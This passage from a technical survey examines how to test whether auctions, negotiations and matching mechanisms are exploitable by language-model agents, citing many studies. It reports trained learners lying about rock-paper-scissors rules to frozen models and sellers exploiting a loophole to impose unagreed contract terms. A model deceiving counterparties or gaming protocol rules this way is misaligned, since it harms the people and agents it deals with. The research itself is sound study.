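The deviation gain is only 5, but the honest player loses all 50. A tester who recorded only the learner's earnings would badly underestimate the harm. The experiments have the same pattern. Piche and colleagues trained cooperative agents to maximise both players' total payoff and selfish agents to maximise their own. Two cooperative agents playing each other earned an average of 49.9 each. When a cooperative agent played a selfish one, the selfish agent earned 50.6, hardly more, while the cooperative agent's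 payoff fell to 17.5.

Piche and colleagues then trained learners against two frozen OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort and GPT-5 nano. The learners learned to exploit both. Against GPT-5 nano, the learner pulled ahead after about 150 updates, and the gap kept growing as its reward rose and the model's fell. Because of the cost of using GPT-5 nano, they did only one training run against it, compared with three against GPT-OSS-120B. They report learning curves but no final payoffs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

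The learners sometimes lied about the rules of rock-paper-scissors. In one exchange, a learner claimed that a losing hand was the winning one and asked for the larger share, and GPT-5 nano agreed. GPT-OSS-120B accepted a similar claim. Its reasoning in that exchange was about arithmetic and included nothing about whether the other player might be deceiving it.

This is mainly a weakness of the models, because both players know the rules of the game and an agent that checked the claim would reject it. But a player cannot check a lie about the other player's hand until the round is over. An honest player who believes such lies loses money under these rules even if it reasons perfectly about everything else.

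### An agent that retaliates

Piche and colleagues wanted an agent that cooperates without being easy to exploit. They adapted a training method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better things went after it than in other runs of the same game. Ordinary training weights an action in round *t* by the agent's own advantage, *A₁(t)*. Advantage Alignment also uses the other player's advantage, *A₂(t)*:

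*weight = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)*

The sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. The discount factor *γ* gives recent rounds more influence, and *β* sets the strength of the extra term. If earlier rounds went well for the agent, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the other player. If they went badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the other player.

In Trust-and-Split, *β* is 2 and *γ* is 0.96. Suppose that in round two the agent gives up the coins, which has an advantage of −0.1 for itself and 0.5 for the other player. If the agent's own advantage in round one was 1, the weight is −0.1 + 0.92 = 0.82, so training makes giving up the coins more likely. If its advantage in round one was −1, the weight is −0.1 − 0.92 = −1.02, so training makes it less likely. If *β* were 0, the weight would be −0.1 whatever had happened in round one, and the agent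 would learn to be greedy.

The agent trains against current and earlier versions of itself and learns something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Training requires the other player's rewards, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player sees.

Against selfish agents, the Advantage Alignment agent earned 26.2 per round and they earned 30.0. These scores are close to what exact tit-for-tat would produce. Against tit-for-tat, a greedy player would earn 52.5 in the first round and 27.5 in each of the other nine, for an average of 30.0. It would earn more by cooperating throughout, at 50 per round. When Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agent and trained learners against it in eight runs, the learners came to cooperate.

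All these experiments used the same protocol, so the difference must lie in the frozen agents. A learner can exploit GPT-5 nano but may gain almost nothing against an agent that retaliates. However, retaliation works only if the players meet again. In a one-round game, a greedy learner could keep its gain. Even over ten rounds, a learner that knew when the game would end could cooperate for nine and take everything in the last. Against exact tit-for-tat, that adds only about 0.25 per round on average if the learner is honest about its hand, which would be hard to see on a learning curve.

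Advantage Alignment also does not always work. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight training runs produced agents that always asked for everything. Such agents are hard to exploit too, but they earn only 27.5 each when they play each other. A test that measured only exploitability would miss this failure.

### Learners that find too little, or too narrow a gain

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to negotiate with a fixed GPT-4.1. They chose a fixed opponent partly because it keeps the rewards stationary. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself, and then trained against GPT-4.1 with GRPO.

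Imitation helped the smaller buyer. In negotiations where a profitable deal was possible, it closed 70% of deals, up from 54%, and its share of the surplus in closed deals rose from 22% to 41%. Reinforcement learning then made its strategy worse, cutting that share to 20%. Before that stage, the buyer earned about 28% of the available surplus per negotiation, counting failures as zero. Afterwards, it could not have earned more than about 20% even by closing every deal.

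Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Its profit term was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so training pushed the models to close deals whatever the price. This cannot fully explain the smaller buyer's results, because its average profit also fell. The models could earn up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points by issuing valid commands and making consistent offers, regardless of profit, which may have weakened the incentive to bargain well.

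The buyer trained only by imitation had already found a better strategy against GPT-4.1, so the failure of reinforcement learning here is not evidence that the model is hard to exploit. A tester who keeps the best of several candidates should therefore include the learner's earlier versions among them.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training, can also determine whether a learner improves. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers to negotiate contracts with several terms. The score runs from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal. Their smallest seller, a version of Google's Gemma 4, gained only 0.001 from training at the standard learning rate, compared with 0.037 at three times that rate and 0.050 at ten times. Each figure comes from one training run.

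The gain of 0.050 depended on the buyer. The sellers had trained against two frozen OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Tabacof and Joglekar then tested them against two new buyers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The seller trained at the highest rate gained about 0.11 against Terra and lost about 0.01 against Sonnet 5, as calculated from the average score and the difference between the two buyers.

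The learner's strategy may exploit a weakness that OpenAI's models share, although one test buyer from each company is too few to be sure. Such narrow learning is a failure if the goal is a good all-round negotiator, but it may be just what is needed to find one agent's weaknesses. In that case, the learner must train and be scored against that agent.

When the two largest sellers were trained at the standard rate, the buyers lost about 90% as much as the sellers gained. At triple that rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, because the contracts were worth more in total. The sellers had therefore learned partly how to make better deals, so a tester who counted their whole improvement as exploitation would overstate the problem.

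### A loophole in the rules

Tabacof and Joglekar's experiment also had a flaw in its protocol. During training, a seller could add new terms when it accepted an offer, and the program applied them before closing the deal. The seller could thus hold the buyer to terms the buyer had never agreed to.

The final tests ignored terms added in this way, but some sellers kept adding them. The small seller trained at the highest learning rate did so in 56% of the acceptances that closed a deal, compared with 5% or less for untrained sellers and those trained at the standard rate. This suggests that using the loophole was rewarded in training.

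This trick closes the deal before the buyer can object, so even a perfectly rational buyer would be exposed to it, whereas the false claims about rock-paper-scissors rely on the other side's gullibility. A tester can look for such loopholes by running the learned strategy against very different counterparties, since a gain that persists against all of them is more likely to come from the rules. Tabacof and Joglekar do not report how much the loophole contributed to the sellers' rewards during training.

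## Do AI agents exploit the rules, or do they merely fail to report truthfully?

A best-response learner misreports because doing so earned it higher rewards in training. A language model with no training on the protocol may also misreport, but not necessarily to exploit the rules. It may have misunderstood them, or its answers may vary from one run to the next.

### Strategy, error and noise

A misreport is strategic if the agent makes it because the rules reward it. It is an error if it comes from a consistent mistake, such as bidding below its true value in an auction where a lower bid does not reduce the price the bidder pays. It is noise if it changes at random when the agent faces the same situation again. Better rules can remove the incentive for strategic misreports, but they do little to correct an agent that misunderstands the rules.

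Profit alone does not show whether an agent exploits the rules or merely fails to report truthfully. Suppose each of four agents values the item at 0.8 and bids against the uniform rival from the earlier examples, first in a second-price auction and then in a first-price auction.

| Agent | Second-price bid | Average profit | First-price bid | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0 |
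| Strategic | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Always bids three quarters of its value | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Bids 0.6 or 1.0 at random | 0.6 or 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.6 or 1.0 | −0.04 |

In the first-price auction, the agent that always bids three quarters of its value takes 75% of the available gain, so the share-of-gain formula would give it a high manipulation score. Yet it bids the same amount in the second-price auction, where bidding below its value loses it money. The seller in the first-price auction earns less whether the agent is exploiting the rules or merely failing to report truthfully, but the distinction matters for predicting what the agent will do under different rules.

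### The same agent under two mechanisms

A paired design tests for this directly. The tester runs one frozen agent under a strategy-proof mechanism and a manipulable one that differ in a single rule, such as whether the winner pays its own bid or the second-highest. The values are the same in both, and the prompts differ only where they describe that rule. The tester repeats each case several times to measure noise, then compares how far the agent's average report moves with how far the best report moves:

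*response = (average report, strategy-proof − average report, manipulable) / (best report, strategy-proof − best report, manipulable)*

The strategic agent in the table scores 1 and the other three score 0. Any consistent misreport under the strategy-proof rule is an error, because misreporting cannot improve the agent's outcome there. The comparison assumes that the agent makes similar errors under both rules and does not behave differently because it recognises a test.

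The tester can also vary the reward for misreporting gradually. Suppose the winner pays a fraction *k* of its own bid plus 1 − *k* of the rival's bid. Against the uniform rival, a bid of *x* earns *vx* − (1 + *k*)*x*²/2 on average. The best bid is *v*/(1 + *k*), and the deviation gain is *k*²*v*²/(2(1 + *k*)). As *k* rises from 0 to ½ and then 1, a strategic bidder with a value of 0.8 would lower its bid from 0.8 to about 0.53 and then 0.4. In a separate test, the tester can multiply all the sums of money by ten. The best bid stays the same share of the value, so a misreport that becomes a smaller share of the value was probably due to carelessness.

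*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) provides data for such a comparison. Language models bid in first-price, second-price and third-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of one's value in the first-price auction, exactly one's value in the second-price auction and twice one's value in the third-price auction.

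| Average bid as a share of value | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

From the second-price to the first-price auction, GPT-4o's bids fell only 18% as much as the equilibrium bids, and in the third-price auction they did not rise at all. A tester who ran only the first-price auction would have seen GPT-4o earn more than a truthful bidder and might have called it strategic. In the second-price auction, a bidder who always bids 88% of its value against truthful rivals earns about 4% less profit than a truthful bidder.

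These misreports were not mainly noise either. Before each bid, the models wrote a short plan, and about 40% of the plans in sealed-bid auctions were exact duplicates of another plan the same model wrote for the same value and prompt. The most common plan in the second-price auction was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, a strategy that makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid.

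Explaining the rules brought bids closer to the true values. In the second-price auction, where values ranged from $0 to $49, bids missed the true value by $3.20 on average. A prompt that described what happens after winning and after losing cut this to $1.29. A shorter prompt, which explained that a bid determines whether one wins but not what one pays, cut it to $1.95. Although the shorter prompt improved the bids, none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point, so an agent's own explanation is not enough to tell whether it understood the rules.

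### Thirty truthful bids, and one

Albayaydh and Zhao tested only a strategy-proof mechanism, without a manipulable one for comparison. Three copies of a model bid for one item in a sealed second-price auction, with values such as 40, 65 and 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid its exact value in only 1 of 30 trials, and the bids ranged from 75 to 100.

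Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that strategy-proofness held in practice for one model but not for the other. But if the other two bidders were truthful, every bid from 75 to 100 won the item at a price of 65, for the same profit of 25, so Llama 3.1's misreports gained it nothing. The misreports also had no clear direction. The winning bids averaged 0.93 below the true value, with a standard error of about 0.99, which looks more like noise than strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao define a violation as a misreport that changes the outcome in the agent's favour, and by that definition neither model's winning bids contained any.

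The evidence is also thin. Both models are small, and Scout's winning bid of 90 in every trial suggests that the 30 trials repeated a single case. An initial run made Scout look less truthful because the program that read the bids took the first number in each response instead of the last, so it sometimes mistook a number in the model's reasoning for the bid.

Other choices by the tester can distort results in the same way. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small reasoning models a value, a list of possible bids and the estimated chance of winning with each. The winner would pay its own bid, so the models only had to multiply each bid's chance of winning by its profit and choose the largest result. They made few arithmetic errors, but often worked out the best bid and then chose another.

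Some of this came from how the models were tested. When the testers stopped the models after 768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the models achieved 42% to 85% of the improvement that exact calculation offers over answering without reasoning. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models achieved 91% to 100%. The weakest model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, rose from 42% to 84% at the shorter limit when the testers marked its reasoning as finished before asking for an answer.

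When the models answered incorrectly, they tended to choose the highest bid on the menu. This was also the closest to a truthful bid, because every option was below the agent's value. An agent can therefore look honest because it fails to exploit the rules. Misunderstanding the rules can also make an agent look strategic.

### Misreports in matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies markets without prices, in which agents rank possible partners and a procedure pairs them up. Its examples include school admissions and hiring.

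Under the Boston mechanism, every student first applies to their top-ranked school, and each school permanently admits its highest-priority applicants until it is full. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, which may already be full. A student who prefers a popular school but has high priority only at her second choice may therefore do better by ranking the second choice first. Deferred acceptance removes the risk of losing a place at the second choice by ranking the popular school first, because all places are provisional until the end. If the popular school rejects her, she can still displace a lower-priority student at the next one, so truthful ranking is optimal for students.

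Under deferred acceptance, however, a student may hold a place for a while, force others to look elsewhere, and then lose it. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) finds applications that displaced other students without benefiting the applicant, removes them and runs the procedure again. This gives some students better places, but the mechanism is no longer strategy-proof.

Hoshino and colleagues found that language models reported their preferences truthfully far more often than human subjects in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance and EADA. Truthful reports do not prove that the agents understood the rules, because an agent that always tells the truth would do the same under any mechanism. A profitable misreport under the Boston mechanism would not prove that an agent was acting strategically either, because an agent that always puts a safe option first could benefit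 there without responding to the rules.

Agents were not always more truthful under top trading cycles than under EADA, which is a further reason for caution. Top trading cycles is a strategy-proof mechanism in which students in effect swap priorities at different schools, so agents that misreported only for gain should have been more truthful under it.

Zhu and colleagues found similar errors under deferred acceptance. Four older models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order on average, although misreporting could not help them. When the prompt included an explanation that a rejection only sends the application to the next school, the figure fell to 0.2%.

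### What happens when agents can see the payoffs?

Showing the agent a table of payoffs is another way to distinguish strategic misreporting from error. An agent that misreports because it cannot work out the best report should stop when the table shows that truthful reporting gives the highest payoff. A strategic agent should misreport whenever the table shows a gain from doing so.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using reports of confidence. Six agents, running on two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed web documents for a query and stated how likely their proposal was to be relevant. A platform selected the two agents that reported the highest confidence, and agents benefited from being selected.

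One rule also rewarded agents for accuracy with a Brier score, 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the proposal is relevant and 0 if not. On its own, this score makes honesty optimal, because overstating a probability by *d* lowers the expected score by *d*². But if an agent's honest report is 0.60 and the cutoff for selection is 0.70, reporting 0.71 lowers its expected score by only about 0.012, so the agent benefits from overstating whenever selection is worth more than that.

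Two other rules make truthful reporting optimal. One subtracts the value of being selected from the agent's payment, leaving only the accuracy score. The other also subtracts that value, then adds a reward for relevant selected proposals and a charge for displacing other agents. The table gives the share of agents that should have fallen below the cutoff but reported high enough confidence to pass it.

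| Rule | Payoff table | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | No | 0% |
| Selection benefit only | No | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit and accuracy score | No | 51.6% |
| Selection benefit and accuracy score | Yes | 75.3% |
| Accuracy score, selection benefit subtracted | Yes | 2.1% |
| The same, plus reward and displacement charge | Yes | 0.8% |

The last three rows form a paired design in which only the payoff rule changed. Misreporting was common when it raised the agents' payoff and almost disappeared when it did not, which is strong evidence of strategy. The rows without a table also suggest strategy, since agents exaggerated less when inaccuracy lowered their payoff. The table may not be the only cause of the rise from 51.6% to 75.3%, because the runs with a table also gave agents the competing reports and a fixed list of allowed answers.

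Zhou and colleagues did not test the two truthful rules without a table, so it is unclear whether the agents would have recognised on their own that exaggerating no longer benefited them. Even with the table, the agents failed to choose the report with the highest payoff in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the rule.

When Zhou and colleagues asked the agents for their confidence again with no incentive, the answers differed from the originals by 0.185 on average, which provides a measure of noise. With the selection benefit alone, the difference was 0.387. Without the no-incentive condition, a tester would have attributed the whole 0.387 to strategy.

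### Knowing what the other side wants

Negotiators can also fail to exploit information they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. A strategic seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a warranty would offer one in return for a higher price.

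The models identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning but did not reliably use them to get a better deal. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's average result improved and the seller's got worse. The informed seller often gave the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much each side valued each term.

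Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name something to concede and something to demand before every offer. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. An agent's reasoning about its counterparty is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless its results improve too. A model that fails to exploit information unaided may still be able to learn to do so. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer from a smaller Qwen3 model, and it learned to take most of the surplus from its seller.

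### Are newer models different?

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the standard second-price auction, these models bid within $0.03 of their values on average, and many of their plans included a formal argument that truthful bidding is optimal.

Some of the models made larger errors when the prompt described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 of its plans, Sonnet 5 mistook the auction for a first-price one, worked out the equilibrium, and shaded its bid accordingly. A tester should therefore check that an agent can calculate the payment in a few sample cases before treating its bids as a response to the rules.

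The results for these newer models cover only second-price rules, in sealed and ascending auctions. The models made few errors when the rules were clear, but the results don't show whether they would exploit a manipulable mechanism. A model that can prove truthful bidding is optimal in one auction may well be able to calculate a profitable misreport in another. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they need the full paired test.

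### Do changing prompts break truthful auctions?

All these tests assume that the agent has a true value to report. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that language models undermine this assumption because the same model can prefer different outcomes under different prompts. Guo concludes that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a generalisation of the second-price auction, fails for such agents. VCG chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others.

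Suppose an agent bids for one of two flats on a user's behalf. Under its actual prompt, flat A is worth 60 and flat B is worth 40. Under another prompt, A would be worth 10 and B would be worth 80. A rival wants only flat B and values it at 50. If the agent reports truthfully, it gets A and pays nothing because it displaces nobody, so its profit is 60. If it reports the values from the other prompt, it gets B and pays 50 for displacing the rival. Flat B is worth only 40 to it, so it loses 10.

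Guo's proof reaches the opposite conclusion because Guo reverses the sign of the payment. Under that formula, the agent would receive 50 for displacing the rival and make a profit of 90. Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of charge with the standard sign in their second truthful rule.

With the standard sign for VCG payments, a truthful participant's profit is everyone's total value for the chosen outcome, minus an amount that does not depend on the participant's report. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, so a participant cannot gain by reporting the preferences it would have had under another prompt. As long as the prompt stays fixed, the agent's type is fixed and VCG remains strategy-proof.

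Guo's figures suggest that preferences that change with the prompt are a minor source of suboptimal play. Guo estimates that GPT-4 departed from its best available play 15.7% of the time in tests on 500 games. Ordinary mistakes account for 13.8 percentage points of this, and prompt-dependent preferences for only 1.9.

The argument does raise a real problem about what counts as the agent's type. If a user tells an agent that a flat is worth exactly 60, a report of 80 is a misreport. But if the user only asks for "a good flat" and the agent values it at 60 under one wording and 80 under another, neither number is clearly the truthful report. A tester can avoid this problem by stating the user's value in the prompt. Otherwise, the tester can measure how much reports vary between prompts that mean the same thing, but cannot tell which reports are lies.

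In a negotiation, the counterparty's messages become part of the agent's prompt. A seller might therefore persuade a buyer's agent that flat B is worth 80 to its user. The agent would then report 80 honestly, and a mechanism that rewards truthful reporting would not protect the user from overpaying.

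## What if the protocol changes its terms in response to past offers?

Advertising exchanges set reserve prices based on past bids, and a negotiation platform could use past offers to set its fees or the prices it suggests. A buyer may then offer less now to get better terms later, as with the rising reserve price in the earlier example.

A best-response learner can detect this incentive if the tester freezes the rule that turns past offers into new terms and lets that rule run during the test. The learner's state should include whatever information the rule uses. With the rule fixed and that information in the state, the process is stationary even though the terms change. If the tester freezes the current terms instead, the learner cannot affect them, and the test will miss the incentive.

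### A reserve price based on the first bid

Suppose a buyer with value *v* takes part in two auctions. In round one, it faces a rival in a second-price auction, and the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 1. In round two, the buyer is alone, and the reserve price is *β* times its first bid, where *β* is between 0 and 1. A first bid of *b* earns *vb* − *b*²/2 on average in round one, and the buyer then pays *βb* in round two. Its total is

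*vb − b²/2 + v − βb*

A truthful buyer bids *v* and earns *v*²/2 + *v*(1 − *β*). If *v* is at least *β*, the best first bid is *v* − *β*. Bidding that much lower costs the buyer *β*²/2 in round one and saves it *β*² in round two, so the deviation gain is *β*²/2. With *v* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, the results are:

| First bid | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (truthful) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
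| 0.3 (best response) | 0.195 | 0.65 | 0.845 |

As with the rising reserve, a learner whose episode ends after round one finds no gain. A learner that starts in round two, with the reserve already in place, also finds none. The gain of 0.125 appears only if one episode covers both rounds, so the test result depends on where the tester ends the episode.

A low discount factor has a similar effect. If the learner multiplies second-round profit by *γ*, its best first bid is *v* − *γβ*. With *γ* = 0.5, it bids 0.55 and earns an undiscounted profit of 0.814, which captures only three quarters of the available gain. With *γ* = 0, it ignores the second round.

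An episode has to last long enough for a bid to enter the operator's calculations and for the resulting terms to take effect. If the operator averages bids over a month, a one-week episode will miss most of the benefit of shading. When training happens on a live platform, the learner's exploratory bids also enter the operator's data, so the learner faces terms that reflect its earlier experiments rather than the strategy it is now trying. In a simulator, the tester can avoid this by erasing the history before each episode.

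### Testing without a learner

Deng and Lahaie (2019), in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, developed two statistical tests for an advertiser who does not know the exchange's rules. They prove that truthful bidding is optimal for every possible discount factor exactly when two conditions hold:

- each round is incentive compatible on its own
- the expected profit from truthful bidding does not depend on past bids

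They consider every discount factor because an exchange rarely knows how much its advertisers care about the future.

To test the first condition, the advertiser randomly raises some bids by a fraction *α*, lowers others by *α*, and leaves the rest alone. It then calculates its profit as if each bid were its true value. If *û*(*b*) is the average profit calculated this way, a truthful auction satisfies

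*[û(v) − û((1 − α)v)] / α ≤ v × (chance of winning with a bid of v) ≤ [û((1 + α)v) − û(v)] / α*

This holds because, in a truthful auction, a small increase in a bidder's value raises its profit in proportion to its chance of winning, which never falls as the bid rises. Against the uniform rival, with *v* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.1, the three quantities in a second-price auction are 0.608, 0.64 and 0.672. In a first-price auction, a bidder whose value equals its bid makes no profit, so both outer quantities are 0 and the second inequality fails.

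For the second condition, the advertiser divides its auctions into groups, such as by website and type of device. On the first day, it multiplies all its bids in each group by a random factor *m* with an average of 1. After that, it bids truthfully in every group and calculates the average of (*m* − 1) × later profit across the groups. If past bids do not matter, the average should be close to zero. A negative average suggests that high bids lead to worse terms, as when the exchange raises the reserve, while a positive one suggests that low bids do, perhaps because the exchange stops inviting low bidders.

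In the two-round example, the later profit is 0.8 − 0.4*m*. If *m* is uniform between 0.8 and 1.2, the test's average is about −0.005. The test would miss a rule that punished high and low bids equally, so a result of zero would not prove that past bids have no effect.

*Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments* (Deng, 2020) evaluates the tests on over 20 million auction records from Google's ad exchange, covering one large advertiser over seven days. Deng used the bids to simulate an exchange that set reserve prices from the first day's bids, then moved gradually from second-price to first-price auctions over the next six days.

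The test of individual rounds detected the change once the winner's own bid had a weight of 40% in its payment, even when the advertiser altered its bids by only 1%. At a weight of 20%, the test needed larger alterations. When the advertiser varied its bids by up to 20%, the test for past bids detected the reserve prices on every day except the last. The last day's auctions were purely first-price, so a truthful bidder earned nothing regardless of the reserve. The advertiser therefore needs both tests. Varying bids by up to 20% cost the advertiser about 3.5% of its first-day profit, and varying them by up to 40% cost about 12.7%.

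Slow changes in terms are harder to detect. Deng simulated exchanges that based their terms on the advertiser's average profit over either two or four days. Variations of 20% were enough to detect the two-day average, but the four-day average required 40%, because the first day's bids made up a smaller part of it.

Deng also simulated an exchange that used past results without rewarding misreports. If the advertiser's past profit was high, the exchange charged it a fee equal to its forecast profit for the day. Otherwise, the exchange excluded it. The advertiser's expected profit was zero either way, and the test correctly found no effect. Terms that depend on the past therefore create an incentive only if the participant expects to do better under some terms than others.

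### How simple bid changes can mislead

An advertiser might try to test for reserve pricing by adding a fixed amount to every bid. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie et al., 2018) shows that this can lower the reserve. Suppose a seller sees bids of $1 in 60% of auctions and $3 in the other 40%, all from one buyer. A reserve of $1 would earn $1 per auction and a reserve of $3 would earn $1.20, so the seller chooses $3. If the buyer adds $1 to every bid, a reserve of $2 would earn $2 and a reserve of $4 would earn $1.60, so the seller lowers the reserve to $2.

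Multiplying the bids avoids this problem. If the buyer doubles every bid, the revenue from each possible reserve doubles too, and the seller's chosen reserve rises from $3 to $6. Deng and Lahaie's tests use multiplication for this reason.

The advertiser's groups must also match the seller's. Suppose the seller sets one reserve for each website, and the advertiser randomly raises half its bids on a website and lowers the other half. Both halves face the same reserve the next day, so comparing them cannot show whether higher bids raise the reserve. Lahaie and colleagues found that such mismatched tests were inconclusive on real auction data. *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, an earlier workshop version by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, adds that a seller's other business rules can hide the effect. For example, higher bids will not raise a reserve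 that is already at the seller's cap.

### Common and personal reserve prices

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, in a 2020 version of their work on reserve prices, study two bidders who draw new values between 0 and 1 in every auction. The seller sets a common reserve that would have maximised revenue on both bidders' recent bids. If both bid truthfully, the reserve settles at 0.5. One bidder can lower it to about 0.378 by bidding 0.378 whenever its value is between 0.378 and 0.667, and bidding truthfully otherwise. Its average profit rises from 0.083 to 0.109, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.383. The seller would have earned 0.333 with no reserve, so one bidder's shading removes about 40% of the revenue the reserve adds.

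As in split-the-difference bargaining, a little shading saves the bidder much more than it costs. Shading that lowers the reserve by a small amount *ε* saves the bidder an amount of order *ε* and costs it an amount of order *ε*² in lost auctions. A bidder with no competition can push the reserve almost to zero.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh remove the incentive by giving each bidder a personal reserve that depends only on the other bidders' bids. Only the highest bidder can win, and only if its bid meets its reserve. They prove that, after any history, truthful bidding is a best response if the others are truthful from then on. With enough past auctions, the seller earns almost as much as if it had known the distribution of values from the start. This requires at least two bidders with similar value distributions, although small differences between the distributions reduce revenue only slightly.

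If only the highest bidder can win, the item sometimes goes unsold even though another bidder has met its own reserve. But selling instead to the highest bidder among those who met their reserves creates an incentive to overbid. Although a bidder cannot lower its own reserve, it can profit by raising its rival's. If it bids 1 whenever its value is above 0.5, the rival's reserve rises to 1, which excludes the rival from every auction and raises the bidder's average profit by half, from 1/12 to 1/8.

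### How much revenue is worth the incentive to shade?

A seller may accept some incentive to shade in return for higher revenue. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (Deng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score for comparing pricing rules, based on how a buyer's profit changes when it scales all its bids up or down slightly. A score of 1 means that slight scaling brings no benefit, and a lower score means a stronger incentive to shade. A first-price auction scores 0. In simulations with data from Google's ad exchange, revenue-maximising reserves based on past bids lowered the score of a second-price auction from 1 to 0.8. Deng notes that a one-in-five chance of a first-price auction lowers the score by the same amount.

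The score is easier to calculate than the deviation gain because it does not require a best response. However, it shows only whether a small change would benefit the buyer, not how far the buyer should shade its offers or how much it could gain.

Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2021), in *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, use this score to study a seller that has no reserve in the first stage and bases the second-stage reserve on first-stage bids. If doubling all the bids would double the reserve, then

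*score = 1 − R/W*

where *R* is the average revenue that comes from the reserve and not from competing bids, and *W* is the average value the buyer gets from first-stage auctions. Every increase in revenue from the reserve therefore comes with a proportional increase in the incentive to shade. In the two-round example, *R* is 0.4 and *W* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the score is 0.375.

A less predictable reserve can improve this trade-off. Deng and colleagues consider sellers that choose at random among several reserves, such as the median past bid or the bid that 90% of past bids fall below. The seller gives each option a weight that depends on how much revenue it would have earned. A buyer that shades its bids then changes the weights as well as the reserves, and the right weights can make shading less attractive.

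Deng and colleagues tested such rules on over 100,000 auctions for one publisher's advertising space over two consecutive days. The best rule they tried kept the score nearly flat on the first day's data as revenue began to rise. The worst was the exponential mechanism, a method from privacy research that sellers in large markets can use to limit manipulation. These rankings depend on how bids are distributed, and the order reversed in a simulated market with a different distribution. Some rules can push the score above 1, which gives buyers a reason to bid more than their value.

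### Protocols that learn while they run

An operator can learn a whole mechanism from participants' behaviour, not just a reserve price. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that bidders may manipulate this learning as well as their bids in each auction, and compares the threat to poisoning a machine-learning system's training data.

*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a seller that learns a VCG mechanism in a market that never resets. An untruthful bidder can steer the market into an unfavourable state, and the seller may take many rounds to notice and recover. The seller's algorithm therefore keeps exploring and updates its allocation rule and payments only at the end of increasingly long periods. Each period begins with a delay that lets the market settle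 under the new rule. Leon and Etesami prove that the mechanism becomes approximately truthful in the long run, assuming that the market can move from any state to any other in a single round. A test that covers only the early rounds could therefore find a gain from untruthful bidding that later shrinks.

Manipulation also limits how well an operator can learn. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) model a leader who estimates a follower's private type from noisy observations of its actions, then uses the estimate to set incentives. The follower can sacrifice some immediate payoff to push the estimate in a direction it prefers. Güçlü and colleagues limit the expected sum of its squared deviations over *T* rounds to *C*. They prove that, under the best learning rule, the leader's worst-case total loss compared with knowing the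 type grows in proportion to

*max{log T, min{C, T}}*

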